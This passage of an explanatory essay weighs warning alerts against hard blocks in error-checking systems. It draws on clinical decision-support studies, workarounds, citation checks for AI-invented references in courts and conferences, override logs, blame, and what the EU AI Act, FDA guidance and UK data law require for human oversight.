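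A gentler approach has worked in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal, both based on the average of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

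Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show what the physicians would have missed unaided. It also tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The light helps only if the other models detect an error. If all three miss it, a green light could make the physician even less careful.

Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards whether she noticed. A hospital could similarly plant errors in letters and tell the doctor whether she caught them. This would show her how many errors she misses and make errors less rare. In later work on visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback improved people's performance when targets became rare again. It is uncertain whether this carries over to letters, because checking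 a dose against a chart is a different task from searching a picture.

The software would have to block every letter that contains a planted error until somebody has removed the error. The hospital would also need to collect results over time before comparing doctors. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank her against colleagues.

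A related remedy is to have people do the work themselves from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency in monitoring tasks. Doctors would write some of their letters without the AI, which would also give the hospital an ongoing record of how many errors they make unaided.

A random audit of unflagged letters measures the errors that both the checker and the doctor missed. The auditor should compare each letter with the patient's record without knowing which letters the checker flagged, so the sample needs to include some flagged ones.

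Such audits need large samples. In the discharge letter example, five of the 860 unflagged letters contained a serious error. A random sample of 100 would have less than an even chance of including any of them, while a sample of 400 would include at least one about 96% of the time. Two errors in 400 letters would suggest a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 1.8%. This range includes 0.83%, the rate at which close reading becomes worthwhile if an error costs £2,000, so the hospital would have to combine several audits before it could tell its doctors that skimming was safe.

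## What blocking achieves and what it costs

A block acts only on flagged errors, so it does nothing about the unflagged ones that a doctor skims past. For flagged errors, it looks like the natural remedy when people ignore warnings. The argument for it rests on four premises:

1. Warnings leave too many errors uncorrected.
2. The flags are right often enough.
3. Holding a correct document costs less than releasing a faulty one.
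4. Users can't satisfy the block without fixing the error.

All four premises enter the threshold formula in some form, so strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. The fourth is the easiest to overlook, because a log records a block as satisfied whether or not anybody fixed the error.

Almost all comparisons of warnings with blocks come from hospitals and concern orders for tests and medicines. In these studies, fixed rules raised the flags, for example when the patient had already had the same test the day before. An AI checker can get the facts wrong as well as misjudge their importance, so blocking on its flags would probably turn out worse than it did in these studies.

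### When a warning is enough

Duplicate laboratory tests are a simple case because a rule can detect from the record that a doctor has ordered a blood test the patient already had that morning, or one whose result can't have changed. Yet the response to warnings about such tests ranges from almost none to almost complete.

In 2009, an American academic medical centre introduced a new record system with a pop-up that warned doctors about duplicate tests. Doctors overrode it more than 95% of the time, according to *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing*, and within months the hospital replaced it with automatic cancellation. *Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) found that an alert doctors could bypass stopped 42.6% of duplicates at the Cleveland Clinic. By 2022, the clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* reported that such alerts stopped only about 15%,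 and that doctors were dismissing a growing share of them.

Doctors did better in a randomised trial by Bates and colleagues, which *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals* summarises. They cancelled 69% of duplicate orders after a reminder. The reminder prevented fewer tests than that figure suggests, because many of the duplicate orders would not have led to a test anyway. The laboratory performed 51% of the redundant tests in the control group and 27% in the reminder group.

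The most successful warning was used across Alberta, Canada. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* (Weyant, Zelyas and colleagues, 2026) describes alerts on blood tests for infections such as hepatitis and syphilis. The alerts appeared 23,053 times in a year, and users went ahead with the test only 146 times.

| Setting | Share of warned orders that users dropped |
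|---|---|
| Alberta, 2023–24 | 99.4% |
| Trial by Bates and colleagues | 69% |
| Cleveland Clinic, 2015 comparison | 42.6% |
| Cleveland Clinic, 2022 | About 15% |
| American academic medical centre, 2009 | Under 5% |

Replacing the Alberta alert with a block could have prevented at most 146 more tests in a province of 4.9 million people. Of those tests, 103 were for a hepatitis B antibody, and Weyant and colleagues suggest that some users may have needed the result to document a worker's immunity. The case for a block therefore fails here on its first premise.

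The design of the rule seems to explain much of the success. The alert appeared on only 1.4% of orders and gave the date of the earlier test. It was also usually right. Weyant and colleagues compare their 98% acceptance for the hepatitis B antibody alert with 24% in an earlier study, where the alert appeared when the previous test had found too little antibody. A doctor might well repeat that test to find out whether a vaccination has worked since. In Alberta, the alert appeared when the patient was already immune. (Acceptance means only that nobody ordered the test. Some users may have closed the alert unread and let the order lapse.)

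If users ignore a warning because its rule is poor, turning it into a block will only make them angrier.

### Stronger stops against weaker ones

A review by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, found that blocks improved what clinicians did in 88% of the studies that measured it and patients' health in 79%. (TechTarget gives these two figures the other way round.) Blocks did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. In the fourth, which tested alerts for renewing orders to restrain patients, both kinds were better than no alert, and neither was better than the other.

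This evidence is favourable but thin. No study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm. Hospitals are also more likely to write up a block that worked than one they removed. Powers and colleagues conclude that blocks can be powerful but need careful design, constant feedback from users and a proper search for harm.

Of the four comparisons, only the one of duplicate-test alerts at the Cleveland Clinic measured an effect on the delivery of care, in this case cost. Doctors who met the hard stop had to phone the laboratory and justify the test. The hard stop prevented 92.3% of the duplicate orders and saved $16.08 per alert, compared with 42.6% and $3.52 for the alert that doctors could bypass.

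Procop and colleagues did not assign the alerts at random. The hard stop ran at the main campus and the weaker alert at regional sites, so different doctors were ordering different tests. This shows in the savings per prevented test, which were about $17 with the hard stop and $8 with the weaker alert. Still, the large difference in effectiveness is hard to attribute to the hospitals alone, and it had grown by 2022, when the hard stop was about 99% effective and the weaker alert about 15%.

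This block also had unusually good conditions. Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* reports that the whole medical staff vetted the first list of about a dozen tests. Repeating one of these tests on the same day is seldom useful, so the flags were nearly always right, and a doctor who did need a repeat only had to make a phone call. According to the abstract on IVTeam, the block stopped 11,790 orders and saved $183,586 over two years, and the hospital found no reports of harm. But if a doctor had a good reason to repeat a test and dropped the order to avoid calling, it would not appear in those reports, and the dropped order would be counted as a saving of about $16.

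### Typing instead of clicking

Doctors sometimes order a medicine for the wrong patient, for instance because they have two records open. Adelman and colleagues (2013) tested two ways of preventing this in a randomised trial described in Columbia University's *Our Impact*. One group of clinicians saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to confirm them with a single click. A second group couldn't open the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age. A control group had neither check.

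The trial counted orders that a clinician placed, withdrew within minutes and then placed for a different patient. Requiring a click reduced the odds of such events by about 16%. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) gives a reduction of 41% for requiring typing. The measure misses wrong orders that nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous, but making doctors look at the patient's name should prevent both noticed and unnoticed errors.

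AHRQ PSNet's *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* calls the typing requirement a "forcing function", but it is a demanding form of required acknowledgement, since a doctor in the wrong record could copy the details from the top of the screen and carry on. The trial therefore shows that an acknowledgement works better if it makes people restate the fact they might have wrong. For a doubtful dose, a designer could ask the doctor to retype it rather than tick a box.

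The typing took 6.6 seconds per order session. In a later trial by the same group, about 90 of every 100,000 order sessions contained a wrong-patient order of this kind. At that rate, typing would prevent about 37 errors per 100,000 sessions and take 183 hours, or roughly five hours for each error prevented. The doctors noticed these errors anyway, so the time is justified only if typing also prevents some they would not have noticed.

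Wrong-patient orders fell by 35% in an eight-week pilot of the method in an emergency department, but the pilot had no control group. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that the method added an average of 6.2 seconds there, but only 4.0 among staff who were used to it. Typing faster saves time, but it may also mean that people had begun to type without thinking.

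### A rule that was too often wrong

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe and sometimes fatal diarrhoea, mostly in hospital patients. Some people carry it harmlessly, so a test may find it in a patient whose diarrhoea was caused by a laxative and lead to an unnecessary diagnosis. American hospitals have to report positive tests and can lose money if their rates are high. Two hospitals have therefore warned doctors who order the test for a patient on laxatives, and only one went on to block the order.

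*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first, a 652-bed hospital in New York State. Of 89 patients with a positive test, 35 had received a laxative in the previous 48 hours. The hospital began with a warning, and for six months a physician telephoned everyone who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The infection rate didn't change. The hospital then blocked the test for all patients on laxatives, and the rate fell quickly.

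This is one of the few recent direct comparisons of the two designs, and it is weak. One phase followed the other, so anything else that changed at the hospital could have contributed to the result. More importantly, the outcome was the hospital's reported infection rate, and a hospital that tests fewer patients will report fewer infections even if as many people are ill. The share of positive tests stayed stable while testing declined, so the tests that doctors no longer ordered would probably have been positive about as often as the rest. Some of those positives would have been harmless carriage, but others may have been infections that doctors found late. The abstract doesn't mention any search for such cases.

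At Yale New Haven Hospital, doctors could keep a test order that had set off an alert, and in 74.5% of cases they did. In *A mixed-methods study assessing the performance of a clinical decision support tool*, Peaper, Rathod and colleagues (2025) found that 8.6% of the samples from patients on laxatives were positive, which was not significantly different from the rate among tests that had set off no alert. Although the rule correctly identified patients on laxatives, it did not pick out those less likely to be infected.

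Doctors completed 1,165 tests after overriding the alert, so about 100 of those tests would have been positive. Yale's laboratory used a test for the bacterium's toxin, which is a better sign of real illness than the genetic test used in New York. A strict block at Yale could have delayed diagnosis for many of those patients until the laxative wore off. To avoid missing infections, the hospital chose a warning and counted only laxatives from the previous 24 hours.

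A researcher telephoned 100 Yale doctors who had just overridden the alert. Nearly half cited more frequent or heavier diarrhoea, and 28% said that a senior doctor had told them to order the test, but some learned only from the call that the patient was on a laxative. Many doctors ignored the warning, some without reading it, but a block would still have been a mistake. Poor compliance therefore supports the first premise but has no bearing on the second.

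Exceptions can improve a rule that is right for most cases. In Alberta, the designers exempted organ donors and certain hepatitis B tests after a sexual assault, because a repeat may be necessary. In August 2024 they narrowed a hepatitis B rule to cases where the earlier positive result was more than six months old.

### When a correct order has to wait

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, so patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the combination one of the very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter. It should therefore be among the strongest candidates for a blocking alert.

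Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a "nearly hard stop" alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Penn Medicine explains that the alert stopped the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

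| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The university's ethics board at first refused to allow the trial because the new alert seemed so certain to work that denying it to the control group would be unethical. It later allowed the trial, but stopped it after six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm, but HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports Strom as saying that the intervention later caused harm.

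At the usual rate of 13.5%, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the new alert produced about 85 more. There was one known delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the alert was worth the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have had a serious bleed. If it was one in ten, the alert prevented eight or nine serious bleeds and was probably worth it, but if it was one in 500, it wasn't. The published results can't settle this because they cover prescribing but not bleeding.

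The researchers also counted it as a success when a clinician abandoned a necessary order. The delays may therefore have improved the alert's score, and the researchers knew about them only because they also tracked what happened to patients. Any organisation that measures a block by the number of documents it stops will likewise miss the harm caused by stopping documents that should have gone through.

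After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call when somebody ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination. Some had a good reason to, such as HIV, so the third premise was false for them.

The harm a delay causes depends on the document as well as on the error. A contract can usually wait until tomorrow for a second reading without harm. Delaying a discharge letter may keep a hospital bed occupied, and a prescription for a serious infection may not be able to wait at all. Alberta's laboratories avoided delays for tests whose results were already known. If a pregnant woman was already immune to rubella, the system cancelled her rubella test and ran the rest of her standard set of blood tests. It cancelled 44% of the rubella tests in these sets, and nobody had to stop work to clear anything.

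### Workarounds

A block stops people from proceeding by one route. Those with a deadline look for another, and often find one the designer didn't know about.

Blocking can lead users to enter false information. In one study described by Powers and colleagues, the researchers suspected that users typed incorrect values to stay below the level that would trigger a hard stop. In another, doctors had to complete a pain assessment, and many clicked through it by the fastest route even when that made the record inaccurate and contradictory. This is worse than an ignored warning because the original error may remain and the block has added a second one to the record.

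Users can get around an AI checker in subtler ways. Suppose it blocks a letter that tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. The drug is usually taken weekly for arthritis, and daily doses can kill. The doctor, in a hurry, changes the line to "take methotrexate as discussed". The flag disappears because the text no longer contains a wrong dose, and the patient goes home with a letter that gives no dose. Small changes of wording can change the checker's result, so users will soon learn which phrases it lets through.

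People can get around a block by splitting up what they submit. The academic medical centre that cancelled duplicate tests also limited how often a doctor could repeat a test within a single order, but doctors could get the same number of tests by placing several orders. Orders for frequently repeated tests still fell by 8%, perhaps because most doctors had only been accepting whatever the menu offered. Somebody who needs a second signature on invoices above €10,000 may submit two for €6,000, and a writer can move a doubtful paragraph into an attachment that the checker doesn't read.

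Alberta's alerts appeared only to users who entered an order on the screen, so orders on paper or by telephone bypassed them. Most of these orders were presumably routine, not attempts to evade the alerts. To catch them, the designers added a second check when the sample reached the laboratory. It cancelled 90,749 tests in the year, about four times as many as the alerts had prevented. By then somebody had already drawn the blood, so this check saved less on each test.

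At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors accepted the hard stop on duplicates only once they could bypass it by telephone. An official bypass like this at least leaves a record, and the laboratory learns why it was needed. If users have to find their own workarounds, the organisation may not know about them.

Clinicians may respond to blocking by avoiding the tool or borrowing a colleague's access. One hospital blocked a note template until the doctor had stated the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Users said they avoided the template, and the purpose appeared in the notes no more often than before. Other hospitals tried to prevent wrong-patient orders by allowing each clinician only one open record. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 3,356 clinicians and nearly 4.5 million order sessions, and found no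 significant reduction in errors compared with allowing four open records. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* notes that clinicians elsewhere reported getting round such limits with a colleague's log-in. American safety guidance had recommended the limit since 2016, but the updated version drops it.

Doctors at Yale initially accepted 42.3% of the laxative alerts, but many then reordered the test and overrode the next alert, often within a minute. Measured after five minutes, acceptance was 25.4%. That system only warned doctors, but the same behaviour would inflate the success rate of any block that doesn't recognise a resubmitted document.

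Most of these workarounds leave traces. An organisation can compare the blocked version of a document with the released one to see whether anybody fixed the error, and it can look for amounts that cluster just below a limit. It can also count how much work arrives by telephone or from outside the system. If that amount rises after a block begins, some of the apparent improvement comes from work moving elsewhere.

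### Citations that don't exist

Blocking seems ideal for invented citations. Language models sometimes cite a plausible paper or court decision that nobody wrote, and a lookup can usually establish whether the source exists.

Two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In letters that a senator published that October, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for one draft and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both drafts had gone onto the public docket before the usual checks. Wingate then required a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft.

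Requiring lawyers to attach a printout of each decision they cite can block invented citations, because nobody can print a nonexistent decision from an official database. This works only if the printout comes from a source other than the system that made the error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a judge asked lawyers for copies of decisions he couldn't find, and they submitted text that ChatGPT had made up.

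Checking that the cited cases existed would not have been enough for Neals's order either. The lawyers who complained said the order attributed invented quotations to real cases and misreported the outcomes of some. Software can look up a quotation if it has the full text, but deciding whether a real decision supports the argument takes legal judgement, and two competent lawyers may disagree. A block is much harder to justify there, because the second premise is in doubt. Wingate's second clerk can make that judgement if she reads the printouts rather than just counting them.

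Some courts have used acknowledgements instead. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for drafting or that a person had checked what it wrote. A careless lawyer can sign without checking anything, though the signature makes it easier to punish the lawyer later.

### What conferences do about them

Machine-learning conferences have the same problem on a larger scale. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, found more than 100 fake citations in at least 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. GPTZero was promoting a citation checker at the time, so it had an interest in a high count. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR has hired the company to check submissions during peer review.

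ACL, a conference on language technology, has gone furthest in blocking papers. In 2026 its organisers ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers, and senior organisers then examined every flagged citation. According to ACL's announcement, they confirmed that more than 100 papers cited non-existent literature and rejected all of those papers.

Human confirmation matters because small error rates add up over a long reference list. Suppose a lookup fails to find 0.5% of genuine references, because of a misspelt title or an obscure publisher. A paper with 50 genuine references then has a 22% chance of at least one false flag, so an automatic block would hold more than a fifth of such papers. An author blocked at submission might need ten minutes to supply a link, but one blocked after acceptance could lose the publication.

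The third premise therefore depends on what the conference does with a confirmed flag. A block requires a correction, but ACL's rejection was a punishment that no correction would lift. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research and therefore hallucinated references are not necessarily a big deal*, asks whether a conference should reject, retract or correct such papers, and what one invented reference reveals about the rest of the work. Correcting the reference hides evidence if the authors didn't read their sources, but rejection is disproportionate if the reference came from a formatting tool's mistake. ICLR instead rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it.

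The fourth premise is the weakest, because an author can satisfy the software by deleting a reference that fails the lookup and leaving the claim without support, or by replacing it with a real paper on roughly the same subject. Replacing it turns an error that a lookup can find into one that only an expert who reads the source will notice. A conference that blocks submissions over nonexistent references should therefore ask a reviewer to look at the sentences around every replaced reference. The number of these is manageable.

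None of these citation gates seems to have had a controlled test. ACL's check shows that a lookup plus human confirmation can find many bad papers, but not how many it missed. Nor does anybody know whether authors would ignore a warning about fake citations. Peer reviewers missed the fake citations, but that's different from ignoring a warning, and most authors would presumably be glad to hear about an invented reference before the deadline. A conference could test this by sending a random half of its authors a list of references it couldn't find and requiring the other half to resolve theirs before submitting. It would then have to check the final papers for unsupported claims as well as missing sources.

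## Who may override a block, and what the law requires

At ACL, senior organisers examined every flagged citation before rejecting a paper. Any organisation that blocks documents needs someone senior who can review flags and lift blocks, because some flags will be wrong and some correct documents can't wait. If only one person can lift a block, wrongly blocked documents will have to wait whenever that person is away.

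### Four ways to release a document

Suppose a patient with cancer is about to go home at 17:40 on a Friday. His discharge letter lists 100 mg of slow-release morphine twice a day, and the AI checker blocks it because this is far above a usual starting dose. The pharmacy closes at 18:00, and his next dose is due at 20:00. If he has taken 100 mg for weeks, the dose is right, and holding the letter could leave him in pain all weekend. If his chart lists 10 mg, the letter contains a tenfold error that could stop his breathing. The checker can't open the chart, so it blocks the letter in both cases.

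The delays below are guesses:

| Who releases the letter | Delay | If 100 mg is right | If 100 mg is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor, after giving a reason | 1 minute | He leaves on time | She may believe the dose is right and release it |
| A colleague | 5–20 minutes | He leaves on time if a colleague is free | A colleague who opens the chart will find it |
| A supervisor | Up to an hour | The pharmacy has probably closed | A supervisor at home may not see the chart |
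| The doctor, with a review afterwards | 1 minute | He leaves on time | A reviewer can phone him if the review happens before 20:00 |

A block that the same user can override by giving a reason is really a required acknowledgement. It protects against slips, since a doctor who typed an extra zero will probably notice it when the block appears. It does little about false beliefs, because a doctor who has confused two patients will confidently type "long-term dose". It becomes a formality once users find a phrase that always works, as the Alabama prescribers seem to have done with their allergy alerts. Asking for the last dose the patient received, and when, would work better than asking why, because the doctor would have to open the chart to answer.

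A pharmacist or second doctor who reviews an override request can catch the first doctor's false belief, but only by checking the chart rather than just asking her whether she is sure. Suppose the hospital blocks all 140 flagged letters from the earlier example, and doctors correct 36 of the 45 serious errors. They then ask colleagues to release the other nine faulty letters and the 95 correct ones. A colleague who approves every request without looking will be right 91% of the time and will seldom hear about the mistakes. Colleagues also do each other favours. The hospital can make approval less automatic by choosing the approver itself and showing her the chart before the doctor's explanation.

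One option is to let a supervisor override the block. A senior doctor can accept a risk that a junior shouldn't accept alone, and can resist pressure to empty a bed. But there are few supervisors, and the one who is asked may know less about the patient than anyone on the ward. If she chose the dose herself, her approval adds little. This can happen: senior doctors at Yale had asked for some of the tests that set off the laxative alert. Approval also becomes a formality when supervisors approve requests in batches or let others use their log-ins.

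In an **emergency release**, the doctor releases the letter at once and somebody reviews it afterwards. This avoids the delay that stopped the warfarin trial, but until the review, the patient has no more protection than an acknowledgement gives. The deadline for the review should therefore depend on when the harm would begin. For example, a review at 19:00 could still prevent an overdose, but by Monday it would be too late. Emergency release becomes a formality if users choose it because it is quickest, or if the reviewers fall behind. If its share of all releases rises from a tenth to a half, either the blocks are poor or the normal route is too slow.

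For this letter, the doctor might look for a pharmacist until 17:50 and, if none is available, use the emergency release. A pharmacist would then check the chart before 20:00. A contract that nobody needs before Monday doesn't require an emergency release.

### What an override log should record

Many logs record only who overrode an alert and which reason they picked from a menu. To revise its thresholds, an organisation needs to know more:

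| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The text when the block appeared and when the document went out | Shows whether anybody fixed the error |
| Error type, severity class, stated confidence and checker version | Shows which rule or threshold to change |
| Waiting time and staff time | Gives the cost of a block |
| Who released the document, by which route and after opening which records | Shows whether a route has become a formality |
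| A later verdict from somebody who compared the document with the facts | Shows whether the flag was right |

The log also has to include flags that users accepted. Suppose the hospital blocks 200 letters over three months. Doctors correct 80 and get the other 120 released unchanged. An auditor finds a serious error in four of those 120, or about 3%. That is below the 4.2% threshold for blocking a £2,000 error in the earlier example, so a hospital that looked only at overrides would replace the block with a warning. But if the auditor also finds that 70 of the 80 corrected letters originally contained a real error, then 74 of the 200 flags were right, or 37%, and the block should stay.

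The log can also reveal people who never disagree with the software. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that monitoring should identify reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have assessed its output. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. Ranking staff by how often they override would undermine that confidence.

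### Liability for ignored alerts

The same log can become evidence after an accident. If a patient dies of an overdose, the family's lawyer can show that the doctor closed a correct warning after half a second. If there was no warning, the lawyer will ask the hospital why not. Adding an alert therefore gives the hospital some protection and moves part of the blame to whoever closes it. The doctor learned to close alerts unread after seeing thousands of useless ones, but nobody is likely to sue over those.

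This helps explain why Khan and Schnipper found pressure to add alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Kesselheim and colleagues similarly argued in *Health Affairs* in 2011 that suppliers and hospitals could cut back on minor drug warnings without much legal risk. They recommended stronger regulation and agreed lists of the most important warnings, so that suppliers and hospitals would be less afraid to cut the rest.

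The protection is also weaker than it looks, because each ignored alert adds to the record of ignored warnings. A hospital that removes an alert should keep the audit that justified it, which might show that only two of 5,000 flags were right and that doctors had already noticed both problems. Courts will differ on how much weight to give the audit, but removing an alert on that basis seems easier to defend than keeping a warning the hospital knew nobody read.

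### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

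One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over. In both cases, the design made people's mistakes much more likely.

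A doctor who releases a faulty letter can be in the same position. She didn't choose the threshold or the number of flags, and she may have had only a minute to check each one. If the hospital's inquiry stops once it finds that she signed the letter, the next doctor will work under the same conditions.

Someone must still have the authority to release a blocked document. The checker has no data on how much pain the patient would be in over the weekend. If nobody can weigh that pain against the risk of an overdose, whoever set the threshold has in effect already decided for every patient. The patient also needs someone to question about the decision. The approver should be accountable for it, because otherwise they have little reason to open the chart.

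I think the reply is right, but it doesn't refute most of Elish's argument. She objects to responsibility without control, and the remedy is to give approvers enough time, the chart and the power to refuse. Approvers should then answer for what they could have checked, and the people who run the checker should answer for its false flags. An inquiry could ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen and the same few minutes would have caught the error, because if not, blaming the doctor won't prevent another one.

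### What the AI Act, the FDA and UK law require

None of the texts discussed here requires an AI checker to block a document rather than warn about it. Their rules mostly concern whether people can understand and overrule the software.

**The EU AI Act.** The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Their suppliers have to design them so that the people in charge of oversight can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

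- understand the system's limits and interpret its output;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The person who can override a block doesn't have to be the one who wrote the document. A hospital, for example, could give that power only to a pharmacist. But a block that nobody could lift would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The "stop" button mentioned in that article is different from a block because it halts the AI system rather than the document.

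Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An approver who isn't allowed to refuse would lack the necessary authority. Organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though that may be too short to judge whether a rule about a rare error works.

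The closest thing to a required block is in Article 14(5), which covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule stops people from acting on the AI's output until humans agree with it, whereas an AI checker's block stops a human's document because the AI disagrees with it.

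The AI Act only requires suppliers to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan found that trained physicians still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If a hospital gives a doctor 60 letters an hour, she may rely too heavily on the AI despite the supplier's warnings.

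None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
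|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Many document checkers will fall outside both groups. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only improve work a person has already completed, unless they profile people. But adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

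The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that advises doctors. It revised its guidance on such software twice in January 2026. The 29 January version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, and it mainly explains which software the law exempts from device regulation.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must allow the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA (2026) interprets the third criterion as allowing software to inform or influence a decision, but not to replace or direct the professional's judgement. It gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's findings into a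 proposed report for a professional to review, revise and finalise. Software that also analyses the image is a device.

A checker that comments on a prescription fits the third criterion more easily than one that holds it until the doctor changes the dose. The block is still legal, but the developer may have to meet the requirements for a medical device, which gives it a reason to prefer warnings. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which discusses the version of 6 January, software also counts as a device if its recommendations need a response within about 24 hours. The most urgent warnings are therefore the hardest to exempt from the device requirements.

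In that version, the FDA moved its concern about automation bias to the fourth criterion. Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single article from 2004. The complaint about the citation is fair, but recent trials with physicians are better evidence for the concern.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The new rules apply to "significant" decisions about people, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but a minister may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) gives 5 February 2026 as the date the changes took effect.

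In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists what a meaningful reviewer should be able to do. She should:

- assess the decision while she can still affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take the relevant data into account.

This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. A colleague who approves every request unread would not meet these criteria. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the draft could still change. The ICO plans to use the guidance for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

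### Is a hold an automated decision?

Suppose a woman applies for a mortgage and has two weeks to complete the purchase of a flat. The bank's AI checker flags her payslips as not matching the income on the form, and the software holds her application until an officer reviews it. That takes three weeks, and by then she has lost the flat. The officer then approves the mortgage, so the software never refused her application.

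Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have used these rights against SCHUFA, and the lender might not have been able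 to explain the score.

The applicant can argue that her hold is a decision for much the same reasons. The software judged her documents, nobody reviewed that judgement before it took effect, and losing a home is surely significant. The officer's later approval couldn't undo the three-week delay. If only the final answer counted, a bank could avoid Article 22 by leaving people in a queue instead of refusing them. The ICO's draft supports her argument, though it interprets UK law. It says an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud "can be a significant decision".

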